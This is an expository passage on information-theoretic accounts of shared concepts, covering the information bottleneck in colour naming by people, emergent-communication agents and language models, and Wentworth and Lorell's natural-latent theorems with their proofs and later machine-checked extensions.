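
A language's naming system is an encoder q(w|m), estimated from the share of speakers who used each word for each colour chip. Its complexity is I(M;W), its accuracy is I(W;U), and an efficient system minimises I(M;W) − β I(W;U). A listener who hears a word pictures the average of everything the speaker might have meant by it. The expected KL divergence between what the speaker has in mind and what the listener pictures is I(M;U) − I(W;U), so a more accurate language produces less misunderstanding.

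The model also needs an estimate of how often people talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data and averaged it over languages. Testing a language with estimates based on its own naming data could bias the result in the model's favour, so they evaluated each language with estimates made from other languages. They also repeated the analysis assuming that people talk about every colour equally often.

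### How close human languages come to the limit

For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the β at which its naming system comes closest to optimal. The efficiency loss is the difference between the system's objective value and the optimal value at that β, divided by β.

They also measured how much two naming systems differ. Suppose that a speaker of each language names the same chip independently, giving words W₁ and W₂, and that a second speaker of each language gives W₁′ and W₂′. The dissimilarity, which they call gNID, is

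gNID = 1 − I(W₁;W₂) / max{I(W₁;W₁′), I(W₂;W₂′)}.

gNID is 0 if the languages have the same categories under different names, and 1 if a word in one language gives no clue to the word in the other. For example, a colour wheel might have four equally common hues, in the order red, yellow, green, blue. Language A has one word for red and yellow and another for green and blue. Language B has one word for yellow and green and another for blue and red. Each word in A covers one hue from each of B's categories, so knowing the word in A leaves B's two words equally likely, and gNID is 1.

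The languages in the survey had an average efficiency loss of 0.18 bits. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, got the same figure by comparing each language with the optimal system of equal complexity, so an average language conveys 0.18 bits less about the colour than it could. The average gNID between a language and the optimal system at its β was also 0.18. An earlier theory, which measures complexity by counting colour words, gave an average loss of 0.70 and a gNID of 0.47. The two theories predicted the most common name for each chip about equally well, but the bottleneck did better overall because it also predicts where speakers of the same language will disagree.

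To test whether any sensible naming system would score well, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language's color-naming system by shifting all its categories along the hue direction of the chart. In 93% of languages, the real system was more efficient than every variant.

As β rises, the optimal systems gain new categories, roughly in the order that Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 for the historical development of colour words. The main exception is yellow, which has a category in the simplest optimal systems, whereas real languages with few colour words have categories for black, white and red. These languages are still close to the limit.

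*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the model to names for objects and animals. In their review, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik list further bottleneck studies of grammatical person, tense, and demonstratives such as "this" and "that". They also describe a study of Nafaanra, a West African language that gained colour words over 40 years while staying near the limit.

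They also report problems with the complexity measure. It often does not increase when a language gains synonyms, and when each meaning has one word, it depends only on how often speakers use each word. On the colour wheel, a language that groups red with green and yellow with blue is exactly as complex as A or B, at 1 bit, but it is less accurate. If someone who sees a hue is 80% sure of it and gives each neighbouring hue 10%, A and B each convey 0.53 bits about the hue, and the odd grouping conveys 0.28. The explanation of why categories group similar colours therefore comes entirely from the model of perception. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik regard most results of this kind as showing how efficiency could have produced human categories, which is weaker than showing that it did.

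### Agents that invent their own words

Neural networks can reach similar efficiency without learning any human language. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' invented codes had much the same range of accuracy and complexity as human languages. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that efficient colour naming is a general property of communication with discrete symbols and does not depend on human biology. If so, efficiency is weak evidence that a machine's categories are the same as human ones.

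Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, separate two goals that are easy to confuse. Imagine a passenger who has only two words with which to tell an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If all that matters is driving straight, the best words mean "straight" and "veering". If the driver should be able to reconstruct the angle as well as possible, the best words divide the circle into halves. Tucker and colleagues call success at the task utility, and the listener's ability to reconstruct what the speaker had in mind informativeness. They trained agents to maximise

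λ_U × utility − λ_I × E[D(m‖m̂)] − λ_C × I(M;W),

where m̂ is the listener's reconstruction and the three weights say how much each goal matters.

In the first experiment by Tucker and colleagues, a speaker agent saw a colour and sent a symbol, and a listener agent had to pick that colour out of a pair. After the agents had learned the game, the researchers gradually raised the penalty on complexity. The agents merged their colour categories and passed through a series of naming systems that covered the range found in human languages. Their system resembled that of Chiquitano at high complexity and that of Ifugao at low complexity.

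They compared each human language with the most similar system from each method:

| System | Dissimilarity to human languages (gNID) | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained for all three goals | 0.15 | 0.024 |
| Agents trained for utility only, with unrelated symbols | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Agents trained for utility only, with symbols in a shared vector space | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Optimal bottleneck systems | 0.18 | 0 |

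The agents trained only for utility were closer to the limit than the human languages in the 2018 study were, but their categories were quite unlike human ones.

A second experiment used 25,000 photographs of objects, each with about 36 names from English speakers. Tucker and colleagues took 100 photographs at a time and checked whether pairs that were close together in the agents' code were also close together in GloVe, a standard set of English word vectors. As they trained agents to be more informative, the match improved until the agents conveyed about as much as the English names do, and then it got worse.

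### Colour words in language models

Language models learn from human text, so they could copy human colour categories without tending towards efficiency themselves. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tested for both the human categories and the tendency towards efficiency. They first asked 39 models to name the 330 chips in English, giving the colours as red, green and blue values or, for some models, as images. Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came close to English speakers, but many others, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, did not. Two models produced categories that looked less like English than like other languages in the survey that have very little text to learn from.

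The second test used made-up words, and the models were not told that the numbers stood for colours. A model saw some examples with random labels and then labelled all 330 chips. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round, and the process repeated. Small preferences in how a learner generalises build up over many rounds, so the final system reflects the learner more than the starting labels. An earlier experiment with people had produced efficient systems this way.

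All four models that Imel and Zaslavsky tested moved towards the limit, mostly within about four rounds. Gemini's final systems covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three models ended with simple systems. Shifting Gemini's categories along the hue direction made them less efficient, as it does for human languages. This check was less conclusive for the other models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

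This is good evidence that Gemini was doing more than repeating English colour words, but weaker evidence that it sees colour as people do. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the colours in CIELAB coordinates, which are closer to human perception, every model matched English naming poorly. The models' categories may depend on red, green and blue values, a notation that is very common on the web.

Models that take images also draw some boundaries differently from people. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that they name typical colours as people do but name other colours differently. They use 21 common colour terms, compared with 11 basic categories in human studies, and may name the same colour differently on different objects.

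### A compression measure without a relevance variable

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about people in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They found that language models compress concepts more efficiently than humans do, and suggested that humans give up efficiency to keep richer meanings.

Shani and colleagues took their human data from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. Together the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They compared these data with the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word) of more than 40 models, which had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. They couldn't include closed models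 such as GPT-5 and Claude because the method needs access to embeddings.

They first grouped each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, using k-means, which tries to minimize the spread within each cluster. They scored agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model scored above chance, with averages of about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and did at least as well as models 100 times its size.

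Agreement within categories was much weaker. Shani and colleagues tested whether the embeddings of more typical items are closer to that of the category name, for example whether "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation with human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.2 for most models. The layers that best separated the categories matched the typicality ratings less closely than the input embeddings did. The test covers only the geometry of the embeddings, so a model might still give human-like answers if asked which birds are typical.

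To compare efficiency, they scored each way of dividing the items X into clusters C by

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster),

with β set to 1. A lower score is better. The first term depends only on the sizes of the clusters. Two clusters of four items cost 1 bit, whether they separate birds from tools or mix the two. The second term is supposed to measure lost meaning. For every number of clusters they tried, the models' clusters scored better than the human categories.

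Only the first term of L comes from the information bottleneck. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no relevance variable, and they use distance between embeddings in its place. Someone therefore has to choose the measure of error, which is the problem Tishby and colleagues wanted to solve. Using this distance also makes the balance between the two terms arbitrary, because doubling every number in the embeddings would quadruple the second term and leave the first unchanged.

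A more serious problem is that k-means tries to minimise the second term. The human categories are lists of words without coordinates, so their spread also has to be measured with embeddings. This gives the models' clusters a large advantage. Even clusters from random embeddings would probably score better than the human categories, because k-means would fit them to the random positions. So the comparison doesn't show that people compress inefficiently, and it doesn't conflict with the colour results, which come from measuring human colour words against a model of human perception. This objection doesn't affect the findings on category agreement and typicality, because they don't depend on L.

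### Equal efficiency with different boundaries

A person's categories and a machine's can be equally close to the bottleneck limit and still be different. On the colour wheel, A and B have the same complexity and accuracy, but the gNID between them is 1.

Real colour space is less symmetrical than the wheel, which is why shifting a language's categories usually makes them less efficient. But different systems can still be almost equally efficient. Languages with words for black, white and red are nearly as efficient as optimal systems that include yellow. When Zaslavsky and colleagues assumed that all colours are equally common, the average efficiency loss rose only from 0.18 to 0.24, but the dissimilarity to the optimal systems more than doubled, from 0.18 to 0.39. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe simulations in which either learning across generations or communication alone could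 produce efficient colour systems, but the two together produced the most human-like ones.

Defenders of the bottleneck can reply that we should compare systems that make the same trade-off. A language with three colour words and one with eleven differ partly because they balance simplicity and accuracy differently, much as "dog" differs from a list of breeds. Agarabi and Dyimini have nearly the same β and similar colour categories. The photograph experiment supports this reply too, because the agents' code matched English best when it was about as informative as English.

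If a machine's categories are similar to human ones at the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy, that is further evidence that the categories are shared, and a machine can fail this test. The evidence comes mainly from the similarity, but efficiency may explain why the categories are similar, which gives some reason to expect agreement on colours that nobody has tested.

How much we can learn about machines from the explanation depends on what the researchers built into each experiment. In the colour game, Tucker and colleagues took the colour space, the perceptual noise and the frequency of each colour from the model of human naming. The results therefore show which categories are efficient for someone with human colour vision and needs. A machine with different sensors or a different job would face a different compression problem. The photograph experiment relies less on human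 perception, because the agents received features from a pretrained image network. However, the researchers compared distances between messages, so the results show that the agents and English speakers treat similar objects as similar, but not that they draw the line between "duck" and "bird" in the same place.

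## Natural latents and the guarantee of translation

The information bottleneck requires choosing a relevance variable. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to avoid this choice by looking for information that several parts of the world share. An agent that sees one of those parts can use the shared information to predict the others, whatever its goals.

### Information that survives or repeats

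*The Telephone Theorem*, an early post in this line of work, compares the world to the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose information about an object passes through a series of stages, such as layers of air around a toaster, and each stage depends only on the one before. Later stages can't contain more information about the object than earlier ones, and the amount can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off. From then on, neighbouring stages give nearly the same forecast about the object. Wentworth concluded that information survives over long distances only if it is carried by deterministic constraints, which are quantities equal in different parts of a system.

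He later emphasized redundancy more than distance. Under the redundant information hypothesis, the abstractions most minds use are functions of information that many parts of a system contain. For example, we can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but we can't work out the velocity of one atom from a patch on the other side of the gear. One way to define redundant information is as whatever survives when we repeatedly pick a variable and redraw its value at random given all the others. The gear's speed survives because the rest of the gear always determines it, while the jiggling of each atom is lost.

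Critics who worked through this material in 2023 found that much of it lacked precise definitions. They could write out a full proof of the Telephone theorem, but the claims about redundant information had only rough proof sketches. They also thought readers could easily take the theorem to show more than it does. It sets no limit on how much information survives, and a chain that copies everything perfectly preserves all of it. It also concerns infinite distances, while most useful abstractions, such as the speed of a gear, matter only at moderate ones.

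Another objection was that redundancy depends on how we divide a system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If the variables are their two positions, each position reveals which side both particles are on. But physicists often instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then only the centre of mass reveals the side. Wentworth replied that physical causes act locally, which is a strong reason to divide the world into patches of space and time. One critic remained doubtful, because the centre of mass also seems a reasonable choice of variable.

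The critics also pointed out that information theory ignores the difficulty of computation. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so their output can contain all the information in the input without helping anyone find it. Wentworth agreed that this and the reliance on infinite distances were gaps, and said he was working on both.

The project also had little evidence behind it. Wentworth had started it partly to test whether people and AI systems learn the same abstractions, but after more than three years it had produced no major published experiments. He replied that he had run some simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits, and that he used experiments to find the right theory, not to persuade other people. The critics found it plausible that a theory of abstraction would help with AI alignment, but doubted that it was a necessary first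 step or that it would speed up the whole field. Wentworth was more optimistic, though he accepted that other people didn't yet have clear reasons to agree.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell then developed natural latents, which allow for approximation from the start. In their 2025 version, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on how to divide part of it into two observables, X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of every combination of their values, but their latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers if she knows only that his latent explains why X₁ and X₂ are related.

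They define two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent L. The error is I(X₁;X₂|L), the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share when we already know L.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out L from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The errors are H(L|X₁) and H(L|X₂), the uncertainty about L that remains when we know only one observable.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, either exactly or to within a stated error.

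Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two concert tickets from the same order. Each ticket shows the order number and its own random barcode. The order number is an exact natural latent, because both tickets show it and they share nothing else. The order number together with the first ticket's barcode also mediates, but the combination isn't redundant, because we can't read the first barcode from the second ticket. The last digit of the order number is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the tickets also share the other digits.

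### The central bound

Suppose that L mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that L′ is redundant. Both observables reveal L′, so L′ is part of what they share. L accounts for everything they share, so it should determine L′. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams for any number of observables. For two observables, a few lines of algebra are enough to show that

H(L′|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + H(L′|X₁) + H(L′|X₂).

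We start by splitting our uncertainty about L′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that it would leave:

H(L′|L) = I(L′;X₁|L) + H(L′|L,X₁).

The pair (L′, X₂) shares at least as much information with X₁ as L′ does by itself, so the first term is at most I(L′,X₂;X₁|L). Extra knowledge can't increase uncertainty on average, so the second term is at most H(L′|X₁). Therefore

H(L′|L) ≤ I(L′,X₂;X₁|L) + H(L′|X₁).

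The information that the pair provides about X₁ is what X₂ provides plus whatever L′ adds to it:

I(L′,X₂;X₁|L) = I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(L′;X₁|L,X₂).

The last term here is the uncertainty about L′ that X₁ removes when we already know L and X₂. X₁ can't remove more uncertainty than there is, so

I(L′;X₁|L,X₂) ≤ H(L′|L,X₂) ≤ H(L′|X₂).

Combining these gives the bound. If L mediates exactly and L′ is exactly redundant, every term on the right-hand side is zero, so L determines L′.

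Neither Alice's model nor Bob's specifies how her latent is related to his. The bound still holds for every joint distribution that fits both models, because the mediation error depends only on Bob's model and the redundancy errors depend only on Alice's. Such a distribution exists because both models give the observables the same distribution.

### Which latents guarantee a translation

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any latent that mediates determines it. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so Alice can be certain that it determines hers without knowing which mediator Bob uses.

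A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that we can compute it from every other mediator. Minimal sufficient statistics have a similar property, and an exact natural latent is a minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for predicting X₂, and also of X₂ for predicting X₁. With a very large β, the information bottleneck would find this variable whichever observable we chose as the relevance variable.

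A natural latent determines every other redundant variable, so it is also the largest one. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other. A pair of observables therefore has at most one exact natural latent, apart from relabelling, as the uniqueness test requires. When the conditions hold only approximately, knowing one latent leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about the other, where ε is the largest mediation error and δ is the largest redundancy error.

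Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has no such guarantee if her latent mediates but isn't natural. Bob may use any mediator, so he could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, because once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. It is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural. If Alice only requires that at most ε bits of uncertainty remain, the same argument shows that her redundancy errors are at most ε.

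The theory can pass the failure test because it explains what went wrong for Alice and Bob in the photo archive. Alice's latent was the setting, while Bob had no setting and in effect used the dog as his mediator. A dog indicates a park and no dog indicates a studio, but each inference is wrong 10% of the time, so H(S|D) is 0.47 bits. So although Alice's latent mediates between dogs and grass, it isn't redundant, and she has no guarantee that she can translate it into Bob's model, even though they make identical predictions.

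Bob's freedom to use an observable as his latent also means that the guarantee can hold without his latent matching Alice's. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of a photograph, and either half is enough to show that there is a dog. Bob's latent could be the exact pixels of the left half. These determine whether there is a dog, as the theorem requires, but Bob may have no variable for dogs. To conclude that the two latents match, we need a further condition, such as that Bob's latent is also natural. In this example, "dog" is not a natural latent over the two halves, because they also share things like lighting and fur colour.

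Two of the objections from 2023 still apply to the new theorem. Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide the world into observables. And when H(L′|L) is zero, a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but computing it might take longer than the age of the universe.

Even so, the theorem offers a way to compare latents without fitting a flexible map between them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how a researcher could apply it to a neural network. Suppose Alice has a natural latent over two sets of die rolls, which she calls the bias of the die. If a researcher finds activations in a network that mediate between the same two sets and can be estimated from either set, those activations must approximately match Alice's latent. The researcher could check these conditions in the network without looking inside Alice's head, but would still need some reason to think that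 Alice's latent is natural.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with Carol, who flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 flips. Before she starts, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, L is the bias, and L′ is the majority result in the first batch.

The bias mediates exactly, because once we know it, neither batch carries any information about the other. The first batch determines its own majority, so H(L′|X₁) is zero. The second batch usually, but not always, has the same majority, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that H(L′|X₂) is 0.058 bits. We can roughly check this figure by hand. An estimate of the bias from 1,000 flips is accurate to within about 0.03. There is a 6% chance that the bias is that close to one half, and then we have nearly 1 bit of uncertainty about the majority. Otherwise we have almost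 none, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

Their general theorem uses the larger redundancy error for both observables, so it bounds H(L′|L) by 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The bound proved above keeps the two errors separate and gives 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits.

So the bias almost determines the majority, but the reverse is far from true. The two batches share about 3.88 bits of information, of which the majority accounts for only 0.94. The majority is therefore nearly redundant but a poor mediator, so it is not a natural latent.

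### Dice, gases and dogs

The choice of observables matters. If each of 1,000 die rolls is a separate observable, the die's bias isn't redundant, because one roll reveals very little about it. Any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but the error bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove grows with the number of observables. They get a better result by treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables. The halves are independent given the bias, and each gives approximately the same estimate of it.

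"Approximately" needs a more careful definition here, because no finite number of rolls can determine a real number exactly, so H(L|X₁) is infinite if L is the exact bias. We could instead measure how much the second batch of rolls adds to what we learned about the bias from the first. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* explains that this is about half a bit, however long the two batches are. The second batch doubles the amount of data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. In Carol's example, one batch provides 4.38 bits about the bias and the two together provide 4.88. If we rounded the bias to a few coarse values, we could recover it more reliably from either batch, but it would no longer account for everything the batches share.

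In a box of gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it precisely from any chunk that contains many molecules. The molecules move chaotically, so the detailed states of chunks that are far enough apart are nearly independent once we know the temperature. The chunks must contain many molecules because the speeds of single molecules vary too much to estimate the temperature from, and they must be far apart because molecules in neighbouring chunks collide with each other.

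We can treat the concept of a dog in a similar way if the observables are two large random groups of dogs. The natural latent is then roughly the set of general facts about dogs, such as how many legs they usually have and how much their sizes vary. A single dog would not work as an observable because it might be atypical, with only three legs, for example. Two people who have met different dogs could learn the same general facts, which would help explain how they can mean the same thing by "dog". But the example assumes that someone has already separated the dogs from the other animals, and we can't assume this when the question is whether a network sorts photographs the way a person does.

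### When exact natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. If L is exactly redundant, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The equality f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) is a deterministic constraint between X₁ and X₂. L must also mediate, so X₁ and X₂ must be independent given L. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them, and that value is then a natural latent. For the concert tickets, the constraint is that both show the same order number.

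To look for constraints, we can draw a graph with the possible values of X₁ on the left and those of X₂ on the right, and a line between any two values that can occur together. If f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), the two functions must give the same value at both ends of every line, and so throughout each connected part of the graph. The largest redundant variable therefore records which connected part contains the values of X₁ and X₂.

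Information theorists studied this variable in the 1970s. Its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information, K(X₁;X₂), named after Péter Gács and János Körner. Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure, the smallest amount of information that an exact mediator can carry about the two observables:

C(X₁;X₂) = min I(X₁,X₂;L), over all L with I(X₁;X₂|L) = 0.

K therefore measures the largest redundant variable, and C measures the smallest mediator. Mutual information always lies between them:

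K(X₁;X₂) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ C(X₁;X₂).

Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, list several equivalent conditions for equality. If either K or C equals the mutual information, so does the other, and this happens exactly when the largest redundant variable also mediates. In other words, all three quantities are equal exactly when there is an exact natural latent. Banerjee (2015), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information*, uses the same two conditions to define what it means for a variable to "perfectly resolve" a pair. So exact natural latents were not new in 2025, although Wentworth and Lorell put them to a new use, as a guarantee of translation between agents. A forum post called *two classical answers to what do two variables share* sets out the connection, with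 examples like these:

| Observables | Largest redundant variable (K) | Mutual information (I) | Smallest mediator (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and grass, if every park picture has both and no studio picture has either | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Dogs and grass in the original photo archive | 0 | 0.32 bits | 0.74 bits |
| A coin flip, and a copy that a new flip replaces 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 bits | 0.995 bits |

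In the original archive, the setting is the smallest mediator. It carries 0.74 bits about dogs and grass, more than twice as much as they share. The difference of 0.42 bits measures how far the setting is from being redundant. Half of it is the 0.21 bits that the dog adds about the setting once we have seen the grass, and the other half is the 0.21 bits that the grass adds once we have seen the dog. Wang and colleagues show more generally that the difference between C and the mutual information is at most δ exactly when some exact mediator has a total shortfall of at most δ.

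They also describe a test that doesn't require guessing the latent. We merge any values of X₁ that give the same forecast of X₂, and merge the values of X₂ in the same way. An exact natural latent exists if and only if one of the merged variables determines the other. For the concert tickets, all the barcodes for one order merge, leaving the order number on both sides. In the photo archive, no values merge, and grass doesn't determine whether there is a dog, so no exact natural latent exists. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that this merging leaves K and C unchanged.

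The last row of the table shows how fragile exact natural latents are. The coin flip and its copy agree 99.5% of the time, but every combination of values is possible, so the graph has only one connected part and K is zero. Any noise that makes every combination possible reduces K to zero, however rare the noise is, and most real observations contain such noise. To find shared information in real data, we therefore have to relax the definition. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general measure that includes K as a special case, and a method for training a neural network to estimate it from samples.

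## Noise, approximation and finer structure in the redundancy-based theories

Wentworth and Lorell's translation guarantee relies on the deterministic version of redundancy, with errors H(L|X₁) and H(L|X₂). A stochastic version requires only that, given one observable, the other gives no further information about the latent. Its errors are I(L;X₂|X₁) and I(L;X₁|X₂). The mediation condition is the same in both versions.

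### How noise weakens the guarantee

Suppose Alice's latent for the two concert tickets consists of the order number and the result of a coin she flipped in private. This latent meets the stochastic conditions exactly. The tickets are independent given the latent, and the second ticket adds nothing to what the first reveals about the latent, because neither ticket reveals anything about the coin. But Bob has never seen the coin, so his latent leaves one bit of uncertainty about Alice's, even though every error is zero. Each further coin Alice included would add another bit.

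A weaker guarantee still holds, which *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* explains with a biased die rolled 2,000 times. If two latents are both natural over the first and second thousand rolls, they give approximately the same information about the rolls. But only deterministic natural latents are approximately unique. In the ticket example, Alice and Bob agree about the tickets and differ about the coin. This difference would be harmless if we knew which part of Alice's latent was the coin.

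The stochastic version matters because some of the best examples of natural latents, such as the exact bias of a die, fit only that version. Stochastic natural latents are also easier to look for in data, since one only has to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. It would therefore be useful to know that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

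This is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly. If two values x₁ and x₂ can occur together, then x₁ alone, x₂ alone and the pair must all give the same forecast of the latent. The forecast is therefore the same throughout each connected part of the graph that links values that can occur together. So the latent can depend on the observables only through the connected part they are in, and anything else in the latent is noise. Each value of the latent must also belong to a single connected part, because otherwise mediation would allow values from different parts to occur together, which they cannot. The label of the connected part is therefore a deterministic natural latent. For Alice's tickets, this label is the order number without the coin.

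The approximate case is much harder. Suppose there are 32 coins, labelled in binary from 00000 to 11111, whose chance of heads rises in equal steps from 0 to 1. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches of 200. The full label mediates exactly between the batches, but its last digit is hard to recover from either one, because neighbouring coins' chances of heads differ by only about 3 percentage points and the share of heads in 200 flips can easily vary that much by luck. The first digit is usually easy to recover but mediates poorly, because it shows only whether the coin favours heads or tails. Dropping digits from the end of the label improves redundancy but worsens mediation. A proof has to show that some number of digits always keeps both good enough, and that something similar works for latents that have no digits to drop.

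### A failed proof and a machine-checked one

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε implies a deterministic one with errors of roughly 2ε or 3ε. Some limit of this kind is necessary because even a constant latent, which carries no information, qualifies if the allowed errors are large enough.

Nobody claimed the prize, and in August 2025 those who offered it published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"), with a factor of 9. The proof began by replacing the latent with a fresh random draw based on only one of the observables. The new latent meets one redundancy condition exactly, and according to a lemma, its other errors would be at most a few times larger than before. The rest of the proof took a latent of this kind whose errors could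 not be reduced further and showed that merging some of its values turns it into a function of the observables.

In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the lemma was false. It probably fails because KL divergence averages over one of the two distributions it compares. A large error on a rare combination of values hardly affects the average, but the fresh draw can make that combination more common.

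By the end of the month, Lorell had proved a version of the lemma that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves like an ordinary distance, so one can add up errors along a chain of distributions. Under this measure, each error of the new latent is at most five times the sum of the three original errors. This bound repaired only the first step of the proof, and Lorell was unsure whether the divergence was the right measure of error for latents.

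Lorell published a complete proof in August 2026, after spending about a month on different ways of using language models to find it. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it uses the original measures of error. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the observables such that, for every latent L,

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(L;X₂|X₁) + I(L;X₁|X₂)].

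The left side sums the deterministic errors of Γ, and the right side sums the stochastic errors of L. The constant C is the same for all observables, and in the first version of the proof it was 1,771.

If the right side is small, this restores a form of translation. Any good mediator nearly determines a latent Γ with small deterministic errors, so Alice and Bob could each work out Γ from their own latents, even if Alice's also contains a private coin.

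A machine-written proof may establish a statement slightly different from the one people care about, even if a computer has verified it. Here, another researcher had already written a formal version of the conjecture without AI, and with minor additions the proof also worked for that version. However, the proof gives little insight into why the theorem is true. Lorell did not write it out in prose, and thinks a proof with a nearly optimal constant would reveal more.

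### What the constant means in practice

Others have since lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. It can't go below about 1.95, because for some observables the best deterministic latent has errors about 1.95 times as large as those of a stochastic one.

A blank latent, which always has the same value, gives a baseline for judging the theorem's constant of 96. It has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is all the information that the observables share. If they share one bit, such as whether there is a dog, the blank latent's total error is 1 bit. The theorem guarantees a better latent than this only if 96 times the total stochastic error is less than 1 bit, which means a stochastic error below about 0.01 bits.

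The problem is clearer with Carol's coin, where her two batches of flips share 3.88 bits of information and the bias has a total stochastic error of 1 bit, half a bit for each batch.

| Constant | Largest useful error when the observables share 1 bit | Bound on the error for Carol's coin (a blank latent has 3.88 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,771 | 0.0006 bits | 1,771 bits |
| 698 | 0.0014 bits | 698 bits |
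| 96 | 0.0104 bits | 96 bits |
| 1.95 (the lowest conceivable) | 0.51 bits | 1.95 bits |

Longer batches wouldn't make the current bound useful, because the stochastic error stays at about 1 bit while the shared information grows by only half a bit each time the batch length doubles. The two batches would need more than 10⁵⁸ flips each to share over 96 bits. The theorem shows that noise is never an insurmountable obstacle, but with its current constant it gives no useful number for the coins and dice that motivated it. A constant near 2 would give one.

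A result for any number of observables also has a machine-checked proof, made mainly with GPT-5.6. The constant in this result depends on the number of observables. The result covers latents that we can recover from any one observable, latents that we can recover only from all but one of the observables together, and the cases in between.

A stronger version of the theorem is false. It would have required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, and limited only the increase in the redundancy errors. Claude Opus 5 found a family of counterexamples, which includes the coin flip and its copy that agree 99.5% of the time. In this example, the stochastic latent records the first flip 1% of the time, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.945 bits, and its redundancy errors total only 0.00045 bits. A deterministic latent that is always blank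 has a mediation error of 0.955 bits, slightly higher than the stochastic latent's. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.045 bits, 100 times those of the stochastic latent. If the stochastic latent recorded the flip one time in a million, the factor would be a million.

The example works because a stochastic latent can mix two descriptions in any proportion through a coin flip, while a deterministic latent is limited to one or the other. It doesn't contradict the theorem about total errors, because the blank latent's total error of 0.955 bits is barely higher than the stochastic latent's.

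### Condensation

Even without noise, a single latent can be too crude. A natural latent over many observables contains what they all share, but often some of them also share information that the rest lack. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, divides a description into several latents and labels each one with the observables it helps to explain.

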